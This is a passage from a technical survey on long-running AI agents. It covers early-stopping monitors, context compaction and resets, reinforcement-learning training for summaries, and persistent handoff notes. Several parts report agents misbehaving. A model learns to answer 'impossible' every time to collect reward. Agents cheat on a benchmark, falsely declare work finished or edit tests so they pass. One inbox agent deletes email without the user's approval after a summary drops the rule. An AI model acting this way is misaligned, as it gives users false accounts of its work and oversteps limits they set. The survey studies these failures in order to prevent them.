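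Reinforcement learning failed when the model wasn't fine-tuned first. The reward was up to 1.8 for a good interval and 0.2 for correctly answering "impossible". Because the untrained model almost never produced a good interval, it learned to answer "impossible" every time and earned 0.2 on the half of cases where that was correct. An agent that did this would give up on every task, including those it could finish.

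### What early stopping saves and loses

BAGEN tests a simple policy, which is to end a run the first time the model answers "impossible". Over all four environments, it gave these results:

| Model | Tokens saved on failing runs | False-abort rate | Failing runs stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 64.1% | 6.6% | 124 of 215 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.7% | 2.8% | 123 of 221 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.6% | 3.3% | 101 of 183 |
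| Qwen3-235B | 38.8% | 4.9% | 140 of 306 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28.2% | 2.2% | 62 of 169 |

The policy reduced overall success rates by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The false-abort rate is the share of checks that wrongly returned "impossible", not the share of successful runs that the policy would stop. A long run has many checks, and a single false alarm ends the run.

The averages also combine very different environments. GPT-5.2 saved 90.9% of the tokens on failing Warehouse runs but only 19.5% on SWE-bench, and 176 of its 183 false alarms came from Warehouse. The Warehouse false-alarm rate appears to count checks on all 128 runs, half of which could not meet their targets. If so, GPT-5.2 gave a false alarm in roughly 27% of checks on the feasible half, not the reported 13.8%. No model gave a false alarm on SWE-bench, where savings ranged from 7.0% to 50.7%. These results are encouraging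 for coding agents, but each model had only 18 to 40 failing runs on SWE-bench.

An "impossible" verdict can also mean either that the approach is hopeless or that it is sound but would exceed the budget. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) object in *StopLoss* that checks against a budget can end runs that would eventually pass. Their monitor instead predicts whether a run will fail if it continues. They fine-tuned small open models on excerpts from many points in past runs. Each excerpt contained the three most recent steps at that point and a label based on the run's final outcome.

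They also give a rule for when stopping pays. Let $g$ be the share of running costs that stopping avoids, $m$ the cost of monitoring as a share of the original running costs, and $r$ the share of successful runs that the monitor wrongly stops. The cost per solved task changes by a factor of

$$\frac{1 - g + m}{1 - r},$$

so it falls only if $g > m + r$. Suppose failing runs account for 40% of a developer's costs and early stopping saves 28% of that, or about 11% of the total. If it also loses 3% of successful runs, monitoring has to cost less than about 8%. Asking the example agent's own model after each of its first 30 steps would mean rereading 3.1 million tokens of history. At Fable 5.2's cache price that costs about 60 cents, on top of roughly $2 for the run's input, so it could easily use up the saving.

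Liang and colleagues found that strong models can cost more as monitors than they save. Claude Opus 5 was the best at telling failing runs from successful ones. On one benchmark it avoided 16.0% of running costs, but its checks cost 44.9% of the original total, and the cost per solved task rose by 34.7%. The small monitor kept 99.0% of successful runs and cut the cost per solved task by 4.5% when GPT-5.6 Luna was the coding agent on SWE-bench Verified.

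Under the rule, a solved task is worth only what it costs to produce. On SWE-bench Pro, the same monitor lowered GPT-5.6 Luna's cost per solved task by 24.2%, but it also stopped 27.8% of the runs that would have succeeded. The lower cost is of little use to a developer who needs those tasks done. The same threshold had stopped only 1.0% of successful runs on SWE-bench Verified. Longer runs, with more checks, may explain part of the difference.

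### Limiting false alarms

*Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows why a developer has to set the error rate for whole runs rather than for each check. If each of two checks lets through 98% of the runs that would succeed, between 96% and 98% will pass both, depending on how much the runs they stop overlap. The paper's method searches for a set of thresholds that keeps the total share of these runs lost within a chosen limit. If no set does, the method stops no runs.

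Developers need many test runs to show that a monitor keeps wrongful stops below a set limit. Even if it stops none of $n$ successful test runs, they can conclude with 95% confidence only that it will let at least a share $0.05^{1/n}$ of successful runs finish. Showing at this confidence level that at least 95% will finish takes 59 successful test runs with no wrongful stops, while 98% takes 149 and 99% takes 299.

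A monitor may also look accurate because it detects hard tasks rather than runs that are going wrong. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) examines this by comparing successful and failed runs of the same model on the same task. The distinction matters because restarting makes more sense if the first run went badly than if the task is beyond the model.

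Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, trained their monitor partly on such pairs. With thresholds set to stop about 5% of the runs that would have succeeded, it saved between 14.6% and 20.4% of all tokens, depending on which of four models was used. On Qwen3.6-27B the monitor saved 20.4%, and a rule based only on the number of steps saved 11.4%, more than half as much.

They also tried restarting stopped runs. Each new run began with an empty history but could inspect and apply the old run's code changes. With a looser threshold, meant to stop 25% of successful runs, this raised Qwen3.6-27B's success rate from 66.6% to 71.8% but used 43.8% more tokens than running each task once. Restarting without the old changes reached only 66.8%.

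### Using the estimates safely

A developer who wants an agent to act on its remaining cost can combine these findings in the following way.

1. Decide what to forecast. New tokens are the right unit for a task budget, and total billed tokens for a limit on money.
2. Record complete runs on representative tasks, several per task, with early stopping turned off. Keep the cost of each step and the final result.
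3. Test simple forecasts first, such as the median remaining cost at the same step in past runs. Pay for a model's estimates only if they do better on tasks that played no part in the fitting.
4. Correct for optimism. If 90% of past runs needed no more than 1.6 times the model's upper bound, and that bound is now 40,000 tokens, plan for 64,000. The example agent, with 70,000 left, could continue but shouldn't take on anything extra.
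5. Choose the stopping threshold on one set of successful runs and test it on another, counting a run as lost if any check would have stopped it. Include the cost of the checks, and leave automatic stopping off if the savings don't cover both.
6. When an alarm comes, have the harness save the work and pause. If the approach is sound but the budget too small, the user can raise the budget or accept a smaller result. If the approach is failing, a fresh attempt with the saved changes may be worth the tokens.
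7. Let a random sample of flagged runs continue to the end. Without them, the developer can't tell a correct alarm from a lost success, because a stopped run always looks like a failure. Repeat the calibration after any change of model, harness or type of task.

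## Summarising, clearing and restarting the context

An agent can finish a task that needs more tokens than its context window holds if the harness frees space as the agent works. The harness can do this by compaction, by clearing old material from the history, or by a *context reset*, which empties the context and starts a fresh agent from a written handoff.

| Method | What the software removes | What the agent continues with | What the agent can lose |
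|---|---|---|---|
| Compaction | Earlier messages, tool calls and results | A summary, sometimes with the last few steps word for word | Anything the summary leaves out |
| Clearing | Old tool results or old reasoning | The rest of the history, unchanged | The exact content of old results, or the reasons for earlier decisions |
| Context reset | The whole context | The handoff and any saved files | Anything in neither the handoff nor the files |

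Compaction that keeps only a summary is similar to a reset. But a reset starts a new session, so the harness has to supply the task again, and a developer can read or edit the handoff before the agent continues.

*KVMem* (2026) explains why no summary is completely safe. The model has to choose what to keep before anyone knows what later steps will need. If two histories differ only in a detail that the summary omits, they produce the same summary, so the model can't tell from it which one happened.

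### One compaction, step by step

Suppose the harness compacts the example agent's history when it reaches 160,000 tokens, and each summary takes 10,000.

1. After step 25, the history holds exactly 160,000 tokens, of which 10,000 are fixed instructions. The harness starts a compaction.
2. The harness adds a request for a summary to the end of the history. The model needs the whole history to write it, so the threshold has to leave some room. Here 40,000 tokens are free.
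3. The model writes the summary.
4. The harness builds a new context from the instructions and the summary, 20,000 tokens in total. If it also keeps the last two steps word for word, the new context holds 32,000.
5. The agent continues with step 26.

Anthropic's API can do all this within an ordinary request. According to Anthropic's *Compaction*, the default trigger threshold is 150,000 input tokens and the minimum is 50,000. The default prompt contains instructions to record the state of the work, the next steps and what the model has learned. A developer can supply another prompt, but it replaces the default completely, so a one-line instruction to preserve code snippets would remove the instruction to record the next steps.

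On later requests, the API drops every message before the summary. The standing instructions remain, but only what the summary repeats of the user's original request is kept. To keep that request or the latest messages word for word, the developer can set the API to pause after the summary, then add them back. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* recommends a newer version, in which the developer's program determines when to request a summary. This version can keep recent turns, and the agent can keep working while the model writes the summary.

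Exact copies of recent steps are useful because the agent may be about to act on a particular error message or line of code. *CompactionRL* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) keeps the last two steps by default and never separates a tool call from its result.

Like earlier versions of Codex, Anthropic's client software can miscount tokens and compact too early. Anthropic's *Context editing* gives an example in which a web search inside the API makes many internal requests. The software adds up their cached input and gets a total of 334,400 tokens, although the real context may hold only 63,000.

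### What a lower threshold costs and gains

For a threshold $T$, fixed instructions $F$, summary length $S$ and $s$ tokens per step, the harness first compacts after

$$\left\lceil \frac{T - F}{s} \right\rceil \text{ steps, and then every } \left\lceil \frac{T - F - S}{s} \right\rceil \text{ steps,}$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. With a threshold of 160,000, the example agent compacts after steps 25, 49, 73 and 97, so 100 steps need four compactions. Lower thresholds give these totals:

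| Threshold | Compactions in 100 steps | Total input sent | Summary tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160,000 | 4 | 9.2 million | 40,000 |
| 80,000 | 9 | 5.3 million | 90,000 |
| 50,000 | 19 | 4.1 million | 190,000 |

Without compaction, the same 100 steps would need a model with a larger window and 30.7 million tokens of input.

Halving the threshold to 80,000 tokens cuts the input by 42%, but it may not save money, because most of that input comes from the cache. At Fable 5.2's prices, the agent would save about 78 cents on cached input. But the five extra summaries add 50,000 tokens of output, and another 50,000 of uncached input when the model first processes them. These extra tokens would cost 80 cents even if output cost no more than uncached input.

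The better reason for a low threshold is that it limits context rot, since the history never exceeds 82,000 tokens, compared with 164,000 with the higher threshold. But a lower threshold also means more compactions, and each one may lose details. If every summary has a 95% chance of keeping a particular detail, and nothing restores it once it is lost, the detail has an 81% chance of surviving four compactions, a 63% chance of surviving nine and a 38% chance of surviving nineteen.

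In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) varied the compaction threshold from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens on long coding and research tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, both with windows of about a million tokens, scored about the same at every threshold. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a 400,000-token window, did worse with early compaction on PaperBench, where agents reproduce published research. It scored 0.38 at the lowest threshold and about 0.60 at 260,000 tokens and above. The test used only three papers, with two runs for each setting, but the gap is large enough to justify testing several thresholds on the model an agent will use.

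### Clearing old results and reasoning

Clearing removes old tool results without summarising them. When the prompt exceeds a threshold (100,000 tokens by default), Anthropic's API replaces the oldest results with a placeholder and keeps the three most recent. The tool calls stay visible, so the agent can open a file again. Developers can exempt tools whose results would be hard to get back.

Anthropic announced this feature in September 2025 in *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform*. In an internal search test, clearing improved performance by 29% over the baseline, and by 39% when combined with a tool for saving notes to files. In a separate 100-turn web-search test, clearing reduced token use by 84% and let agents finish work that would otherwise have exhausted their context. Anthropic didn't publish the underlying scores, so it is hard to tell how large these gains are in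 practice. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a more direct comparison on SWE-bench Verified, in which agents solved as many problems with placeholders as with summaries, at lower cost.

Clearing tool results can't keep the example agent running indefinitely. Each step adds 4,000 tokens of tool results and 2,000 tokens of the agent's own output. Even if the harness clears all but three results, the history after $n$ steps holds $22{,}000 + 2{,}000\,n$ tokens, which fills the window at step 89. The harness would have to compact before then or clear old reasoning too.

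Removing earlier reasoning frees more room in the context window but can hurt performance. When Salle and colleagues removed it before each summary, GPT-5.4's PaperBench score fell from 0.59 to 0.43. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex showed no such drop.

Clearing also breaks the prompt cache from the first removed result onwards. The example agent would first pass 100,000 tokens after step 16, and the API would remove 13 results, or 52,000 tokens. Reprocessing the 42,000 tokens left after the first removed result would cost about 33 cents more than reading them from the cache, while each later request would cost about one cent less. Anthropic therefore lets developers set a minimum number of tokens to clear each time, so that the API doesn't break the cache for a small gain.

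### Models trained to work across several windows

A harness can compact the history of any model that can write a summary. But a model whose training runs all fit in one context window has not been trained to continue from a summary of its own work.

In November 2025, OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (OpenAI, 2025) describes it as the company's first model "natively trained" to work across several context windows through compaction. When a session nears its context limit, Codex compacts it and the model continues in a fresh window, as many times as the task needs. OpenAI reports that the model can work coherently over millions of tokens and that it worked on tasks for more than 24 hours in internal tests.

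On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max solved 77.9% of the problems, compared with 73.7% for its predecessor, GPT-5.1-Codex. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training for compaction, because the new model also ran at a higher effort setting. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) repeats the claim about training but doesn't describe the method.

According to OpenAI's current compaction guide, which includes examples for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, developers can set a threshold that triggers compaction automatically or request it directly. Either way, the API returns an encrypted item that carries the earlier state and reasoning forward in fewer tokens. Developers can't read this item, so they have to test the agent's behaviour to find out whether an instruction survived. Automatic compaction preserves tools added during the conversation, but compaction on request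 doesn't. In Codex's experimental mode, described earlier, GPT-6 Astra can open a new context window itself and search the old ones.

Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) reports that Sonnet 4.5 scored 43% on BrowseComp whatever its "compaction budget", which apparently means the total tokens it could use across several windows. With the same setup, Opus 4.5 reached 68% and Opus 4.6 reached 84%. These scores alone don't measure the quality of the summaries, because Sonnet and Opus are different model lines and the later models may be better at searching. Sonnet 4.5's lack of improvement with more tokens is better evidence of trouble continuing after compaction. Anthropic had also added context resets to stop Sonnet 4.5 from finishing early, but found them unnecessary with Opus 4.5.

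### Rewarding a summary for what happens later

In CompactionRL, Li, Hou and colleagues train a model by having it attempt coding tasks in a window of 64,000 or 80,000 tokens, with up to three compactions per attempt. The model writes each summary itself. A test of the final result determines the reward, and the summaries are not scored separately because it is hard to specify in advance which details will be useful.

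The reward then has to reach a summary that the model may have written thousands of tokens before the end. Training splits each attempt into segments at the compactions. A second network, called the critic, estimates how well the attempt will go from each point, and tokens earn credit when the outcome is better than that estimate. Treating each segment separately would place the final reward right at its end, so an early summary would get credit as if success had followed immediately. CompactionRL corrects for the distance:

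$$\hat{A} = (\gamma\lambda)^{N} A,$$

where $A$ is the credit calculated within the segment, $N$ is the number of tokens the model writes in later segments, and $\gamma\lambda$ is slightly below 1. For example, if $\gamma\lambda$ is 0.9999 and the model writes another 5,000 tokens after a summary's segment, the summary gets 61% of the uncorrected credit.

These results are for GLM-4.5-Air, an open model, with a context window of 80,000 tokens. The tests used 200 problems from SWE-bench Verified and a set of command-line tasks called Terminal-Bench 2.0.

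| Training | Compaction in the test | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | No | 57.8% | 18.0% |
| None beyond the starting model | Yes | 59.8% | 21.3% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | No | 58.3% | 20.2% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | Yes | 62.5% | 23.6% |
| With compaction, but no reward for summary tokens | Yes | 64.5% | 21.7% |
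| CompactionRL | Yes | 66.4% | 26.2% |

Compaction helped this model without special training. But with the smaller GLM-4.7-Flash, turning compaction on after ordinary reinforcement learning lowered the SWE-bench score from 52.5% to 48.2%. Training with CompactionRL raised it to 56.0%. A harness that compacts a model's history can therefore make the model perform worse if it wasn't trained with compaction.

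Summary quality also affects performance. When GLM-4.7-Flash did the coding, having a stronger model write the summaries raised the score from 50.5% to 55.5%. The model's own summaries became longer and more detailed during CompactionRL training, but they became shorter when training included compaction without rewarding the summaries.

Li, Hou and colleagues also trained GLM-4.5-Air without compaction in a 160,000-token window, and it scored 64.0% on SWE-bench when tested in that window. The model trained with CompactionRL scored higher with compaction and an 80,000-token window, but only 61.8% with the 160,000-token window and no compaction. Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, has since used CompactionRL to train GLM-5.2. Cassano and Rush, in *Training Composer for longer horizons*, describe similar training for Cursor's coding model.

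### Training the model to choose the moment

CompactionRL compacts the context when it reaches a token threshold. *AutoCompact* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) instead gives the model a `compact()` action that it can take at any step. A good time might be between finding the cause of a bug and starting the fix. The action replaces earlier work with a summary but keeps the original task word for word.

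The starting model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, rarely used the compaction action, even when the prompt included rules for it. Zhang and colleagues therefore had a stronger model, GPT-5.5-Codex, review its work as it went. The reviewer corrected badly timed compactions, incomplete summaries, and actions after compaction that ignored the summary, such as repeated searches. Each attempt then continued from the corrected version. Supervised fine-tuning on 1,052 records of these attempts taught the model the basic behaviour.

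In the reinforcement learning that followed, the model made eight attempts at each task and got a reward of 1 for each attempt whose code passed its tests. Training compared each attempt with the other seven, then gave every token in an attempt the same credit, including the decision to compact, the summary and the work that followed. Unlike CompactionRL, this method doesn't adjust a summary's credit for how long before the end of the attempt the model wrote it.

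| Method | Context limit | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-PolyBench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, full history | 256,000 | 30.4% | 19.5% |
| Starting model, compaction at a threshold | 16,000 | 28.8% | 18.6% |
| CompactionRL | 16,000 | 32.7% | 19.8% |
| AutoCompact, fine-tuning only | 256,000 | 32.2% | 21.7% |
| AutoCompact, with reinforcement learning | 256,000 | 39.6% | 24.5% |

No run reached forced compaction with the 256,000-token limit, so the full history would have fitted, but fine-tuning still improved results. The comparison with CompactionRL is less fair because that method had to work within 16,000 tokens.

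Most of AutoCompact's gain came with reinforcement learning, which also trained the model to code. But the trained model's pass rates fell when Zhang and colleagues ignored its compactions and kept the full history, so compaction accounts for at least part of the gain. The training attempts were short, with at most 50 steps and 32,000 tokens, so it is unclear how well the model's timing of compactions would carry over to a run of several hours.

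Both methods can reward a poor summary in an attempt that happened to succeed, or penalize a good one that came before an unrelated mistake. Several other methods give the model more specific feedback:

- *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding* (2025) lets the agent branch off to do a subtask and then return, which replaces the subtask's steps with a summary. It adds rewards for how the agent uses these two actions.
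- *Self-Credit* (2026) has the model cite the earlier turns that mattered most when it writes a summary, and training uses the citations to divide up the credit.
- *RECAP* (2026) compares what the model does after a summary with what it would do given the full history. A summary that changes the model's behaviour a lot gets less credit.

RECAP's comparison makes sense for lost instructions. It may be less suited to histories full of failed attempts, since failed attempts are sometimes removed to change the model's behaviour.

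### What summaries leave out

Agents often keep making progress after compaction because much of what they need is still on disk. A coding agent can reread its files, but not a rule that the user gave only in conversation.

Salle and colleagues measured this on ProgramBench, where agents have to recreate a program without copying it, going online or wrapping the original. These three rules appear once, in the user's first message. The summary prompt asked for constraints that should persist, yet the first summary left out an average of 0.92 rules out of three. That average rose to 1.93 by the tenth summary and 2.65 by the thirtieth. Part of the increase may come from the mix of models, because the GPT models compacted often and dropped more rules. GPT-5.3-Codex left out an average of 2.73 rules per summary, compared with 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6. Agents in these runs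 began cheating before the first compaction, so the missing rules don't explain why they started.

The study also examined 44 real coding sessions between users and agents, which contained 269 user constraints. The next context summary kept 81% of them. It dropped only 6.2% of the requirements for what to build, but 35.9% of the instructions about how to work and 36.8% of those about what not to do or touch. A benchmark that scores only the finished program would miss most of this loss.

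*Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) describes a test in which an agent had to tidy an email inbox and get the user's approval before deleting anything. In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted an email without approval before compaction, but it did so afterwards in 30. In 28 of those 30, the summary had left out the approval rule. When the user's next message restated the rule, the agent still deleted emails without approval in 13 sessions.

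On the same paper's wider benchmark, only about 17% of user constraints survived compaction, far below the 81% in the coding sessions. But the benchmark covered mostly open models and included only side constraints, not the product requirements that summaries usually keep.

*The Missing Boundary* (2026) separates the effect of shortening the history from the effect of losing the rules. Agents never broke the rules when the compacted context preserved them, but did so in 87% of runs when it omitted them. The experiment used four areas chosen because violations were common there, so 87% isn't a typical rate. Preserving the rules also seems to have worked better here than in the inbox experiment, where some violations remained after the rule was restated. Perhaps agents sometimes follow a summary that lists deletions as the next step despite the reminder.

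Developers should therefore keep lasting rules out of the text that the model summarizes. They can put these rules in the standing instructions, or have a program extract new ones from the user's messages and add them unchanged after every compaction. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that extracting constraints separately preserved most of them. For actions such as deleting email, the harness itself should also require approval, so that the user's safety doesn't depend on the summary.

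Saving the full history to a file is a weaker safeguard, because the agent has to realize that something is missing before it looks. Salle and colleagues tried this and found no improvement in task scores. GPT-5.3-Codex's score on PaperBench fell from 0.38 to about 0.24.

### Who should decide when to compact

A fixed threshold is simple and prevents overflow, but it doesn't account for what the agent is doing. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had verified several facts about a mushroom named after a film monster. A scheduled summary removed those facts, and the agent guessed "Morel Mushroom" instead of "Medusa mushroom".

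Their alternative, SelfCompact, prompts the model at regular intervals to decide whether to compact. A short list of criteria favours compaction when the agent has finished a subtask or is close to an answer, and counts against it when the agent is in the middle of a derivation or stuck. The model has to support its decision with quotes from its history. When models had a summary tool without these criteria, some used it at unhelpful moments and others hardly used it.

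SelfCompact improved the accuracy of three open models on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of search questions, by 5.3 to 9.2 points over no compaction. Across the search tests, it cost 30–70% less per question. In mathematics, it did better than summarising every 16,000 tokens in 11 of 12 comparisons with roughly equal token use. Its gains of up to 18.1 points over no compaction in mathematics are less impressive because it used several times as many tokens.

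The harness should decide when to compact the context if a program can detect boundaries in the task. Anthropic's sample code for customer support, for instance, can compact after a set number of tickets. For open-ended work, a model that has learned when to compact, or has clear criteria, can better assess whether it still needs the details.

The harness still needs its own threshold in case the model waits too long. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, sets this at 90% of the window by default in its evaluation software. For the example agent, that is 180,000 tokens. Its history would pass the threshold at step 29, reaching 184,000 tokens and leaving room for a 10,000-token summary. But if step 29 returned a 20,000-token file instead of the usual 4,000-token result, the history would reach 200,000 tokens and leave no room for a summary. The threshold should therefore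 leave enough space for both the summary and the longest tool result the harness allows.

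## Keeping notes that survive the context window

A summary kept only in the context is lost if the session crashes, and a new session starts without it, but files on disk remain available in both cases. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) compares long-running agent work to a software project staffed by engineers in shifts, each arriving with no memory of the previous shift. If one agent learns something and doesn't write it down, the next has to work it out again or do without it.

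*Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review, points out that the details of current work, such as a partial plan or a theory about a bug, lose their value quickly. A user's preferences may stay true for months. Agents therefore often keep several kinds of record:

| Record | What it holds | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Progress log | Recent work, findings and next steps | Picking up where the last session stopped |
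| Structured task list | Each requirement and whether it passes its test | Choosing the next job and judging whether the project is finished |
| Version-control history | Saved versions of the code, with short messages | Seeing what changed and undoing mistakes |
| Lasting memory store | Preferences, corrections and quirks of tools | Helping with later tasks |

Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* recommends keeping the log in free text and the task list in a structured format such as JSON, which programs can easily check. It recommends git for the code. Git is the standard version-control program, and each version saved in it is called a commit.

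### A harness for work over many sessions

Anthropic developed its 2025 harness after Opus 4.5, even with compaction, failed to build a good copy of the claude.ai website from a one-line request. The agent tended to attempt the whole site at once and run out of context with a feature half built and undocumented. Later in the project, an agent starting a new session would find a partly working site and report that the job was done.

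The solution starts with a different prompt for the first session. Anthropic calls that session the *initializer agent* and the later ones the *coding agent*, but they share the same tools and standing instructions. The initializer writes a list of over 200 features, each with test steps and a `passes` field set to false. It also creates a progress file, a script that starts the website and a first commit. Each later session then follows a routine:

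1. Check the working directory and read the progress file and git history.
2. Choose the most important unfinished feature from the list.
3. Start the website with the script and check that its basic functions still work.
4. Build that one feature and test it in a browser, as a user would.
5. Set `passes` to true only if the test succeeds.
6. Commit the code with a descriptive message and update the progress file.

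Each part addresses a particular failure:

| Failure | Remedy |
|---|---|
| The agent attempts everything at once | One feature at a time |
| It declares the project finished too early | A full feature list, with every entry initially failing |
| It leaves bugs or undocumented work behind | A commit and log entry at the end, and a basic test at the start |
| It marks a broken feature as complete | A browser test before any change to `passes` |
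| It wastes tokens working out how to run the site | The startup script |

Anthropic chose JSON for the feature list because the model was less likely to inappropriately overwrite a JSON file than a Markdown file. The prompt also forbids removing or editing tests. Neither measure guarantees that the list stays intact, so a developer could have the harness reject any edit that changes anything other than a `passes` field.

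Anthropic reports that browser testing improved results dramatically, but gives no scores for the testing or for the harness as a whole. The tests missed some bugs because the model couldn't see the browser's own pop-up alerts. Anthropic later split the work between a planner, a generator and an evaluator, and kept using files to pass information between sessions.

### Measuring whether notes help

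Anthropic reports that giving Sonnet 4.5 a folder where it could save and read files raised its accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus from 60.4% to 67.2%.

The same account compares the notes of two models playing Pokémon, after 14,000 steps each. Sonnet 3.5 was still in the second town and had 31 files, including many that recorded what characters in the game said and two near-duplicates about caterpillar Pokémon. Opus 4.6 had ten files in organised folders and had won three gym badges, which mark progress through the game. One of its files listed lessons from its failures, such as which attack to use against an opponent that puts its target to sleep. Better notes probably helped, but Opus 4.6 is also a much stronger model and might have got further even with Sonnet's notes.

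Changing the notes while keeping the model the same is a better test. Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Coding Agent Memory Post-training*, using reinforcement learning to train Qwen3.5-4B on shopping, software repair, web research and machine-learning tasks. Before each context reset, the agent had to write a short handoff called `CONTINUATION.md`, and it could keep any other files. The trained agent solved 54.4% of the tasks, compared with 48.0% for a version trained with CompactionRL.

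Blanking the saved files at the first reset lowered success by 14.1 percentage points, and replacing them with notes from a different task lowered it by 11.5. An agent trained and tested with only the handoff file scored 41.8%, so the extra notes mattered too.

A follow-up, Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agent Memory Post-Training II*, taught note-writing by *distillation*, in which a small model learns from a larger one. The small model does the task, and for each token it writes, the larger model supplies a training signal:

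$$A = \log q - \log p,$$

where $q$ is the probability the larger model gives that token and $p$ is the small model's own. If a token in a note has $q = 0.4$ and $p = 0.1$, then $A$ is about 1.4 and training makes the token more likely. If the two probabilities are reversed, training makes it less likely.

On a revised set of tasks, this raised the 4B model's average success from 45.3% to 64.6%. Most of the gain disappeared when the training signal skipped the tokens the model wrote into memory. Skipping the same number of random tokens left the score at 63.3%, so the model seems to have benefited mainly from learning what to write down.

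Replacing ordinary files with dedicated memory tools or with compaction lowered scores by 16 to 17 points. Luo and colleagues attribute this to familiarity, since both models could already work with files. The trained models in these studies had at most 9 billion parameters, so larger ones may do better with unfamiliar tools. Some evidence suggests that notes help leading models too. In *Multimodal Filesystem Memory For Long-Horizon Embodied Agents* (2026), removing either the procedures GPT-6 Astra had written for itself or the step that consolidates its memory lowered its score.

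Notes from earlier tasks have a weaker effect. *REM* (2026) tested them on 99 coding tasks. Agents with no memory solved 24.9% and agents with REM's notes solved 27.6%, a difference of fewer than three tasks. The notes did reduce average token use from 452,000 to 374,000 per task. Two versions that supplied the full record of an earlier run used 637,000 and 768,000 tokens and solved no more tasks than agents without memory. A short note about a related job may therefore be worth having just to save tokens.

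### When to save and how to resume

Claude's memory tool lets the model view, create, edit and delete files in a folder that the developer controls. According to Anthropic's *Memory tool*, the API automatically adds instructions to check this folder before doing anything else and to record progress. The instructions also tell the model to "assume interruption" because its context window might be reset at any moment.

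If a harness compacts the context, Anthropic suggests telling the model so in its prompt, along with instructions to save its progress as it nears the limit and not to stop early. But saving only near the limit is risky. If the example agent waits until its history reaches 160,000 tokens, a crash just before then could lose the findings of 25 steps. A 300-token update every five steps would limit the loss to the findings of five steps and add only 1% to the agent's token use. The agent can write a fuller note when it finishes a piece of work or when a reset is close.

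Anthropic advises specifically instructing an agent that is resuming work to check the working directory, review the progress file, test list and git history, and run a basic test before starting anything new. The test is important because the previous session may have changed the code after its last note. Anthropic also suggests considering a fresh window instead of compaction, because its latest models are good at recovering a project's state from files.

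### Two handoff notes for the same bug

Suppose an agent is fixing a sales report that puts some evening orders under the wrong day. Its context is about to be reset, and it writes this note:

> I found the cause of the date bug in the report code and mostly fixed it. All tests pass except one. Next, I'll fix that test and finish.

A better note would be:

> - Task: fix the bug that puts orders placed after 8 p.m. in New York in the next day's report. The user said not to change the database.
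> - Cause: `day_bounds()` in `report.py` used midnight UTC instead of local midnight.
> - Done: `day_bounds()` now takes local midnight, converts it to UTC and adds 24 hours (commit 4f2a91c).
> - Tests: `pytest tests/reports` passes 46 of 47. `test_clock_change` fails because the day the clocks go back has 25 hours. The test is correct, so don't edit it.
> - Rejected: shifting by a fixed 4 hours, because the difference is 5 hours in winter.
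> - Next: find both local midnights, then convert each to UTC. Run all the tests before committing.

The first note is accurate, but the next agent would have to rediscover almost everything. "Fix the last test" could lead the agent to change the test to expect 24 hours, which would make all 47 pass and leave the bug in place. The agent might also try the fixed shift again or alter the database.

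The second note is enough because it gives the next action and the facts that the agent couldn't easily get from the code, such as the user's restriction and the reason for rejecting an approach. It leaves out the code, which is in the commit. The note takes up roughly 200 tokens, or about 0.1% of the example agent's window.

An agent trained by Luo and colleagues wrote a similar handoff while repairing a web-scraping program. It recorded the objective, the evidence, the state of the tests and the next step. After the reset, it read the file, checked the fix and passed the hidden tests.

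### How notes go wrong

Even a good note goes out of date. A test result such as "passes 46 of 47" may be false after the next edit, so the note should include the commit that was tested. The agent should delete or replace a handoff note once the work is done.

Old notes also pile up. Anthropic's *Dreams* describes memory stores that fill with duplicates, contradictions and stale entries over many sessions. The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) cites a test in which agents became less reliable as irrelevant sessions accumulated around the useful ones, well before the store was full. Anthropic recommends periodically deleting memory files that haven't been accessed for a long time.

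The most serious problem may be an error in the notes that later sessions trust. If one session marks a feature as passing without testing it, the next will move on. Opus 4.6's Pokémon notes record one wall as "CONFIRMED SOLID" along its whole length. If that were wrong, the agent might never try the way through.

In the 2026 tampering experiment, notes from the wrong task did slightly less harm than blank files. But an agent can often tell that such notes are irrelevant, while a false statement about its own task may look plausible. Notes should therefore include evidence for important claims, such as the command that produced a test result, so that a later session can check them.

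Even a correct note can fail if the agent doesn't use it at the right time. *Remember When It Matters* (2026) describes a separate memory agent that decides when to give the main agent a reminder. Its reminders helped when they brought back facts the main agent had seen but was no longer using, though the gains varied by type of task.

### Automatic memory in newer products

Claude Code users previously saved lasting notes with a keyboard shortcut that added them to an instruction file called `CLAUDE.md`. Claude now saves relevant memories automatically, according to Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026).

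Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code lists four kinds of automatic notes: the user's role and preferences, corrections and confirmed approaches, ongoing project decisions, and where to find outside information. Claude skips anything it can work out from the code. Each session loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of an index, whichever comes first, and Claude opens the detailed files as needed. When the index nears this limit, Claude Code reminds the model to merge or remove stale entries. It also timestamps notes written in the standard format. Users can read, edit or delete any note.

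Instructions that must always apply still belong in `CLAUDE.md`, because Claude Code rereads the project's main copy from disk after compaction.

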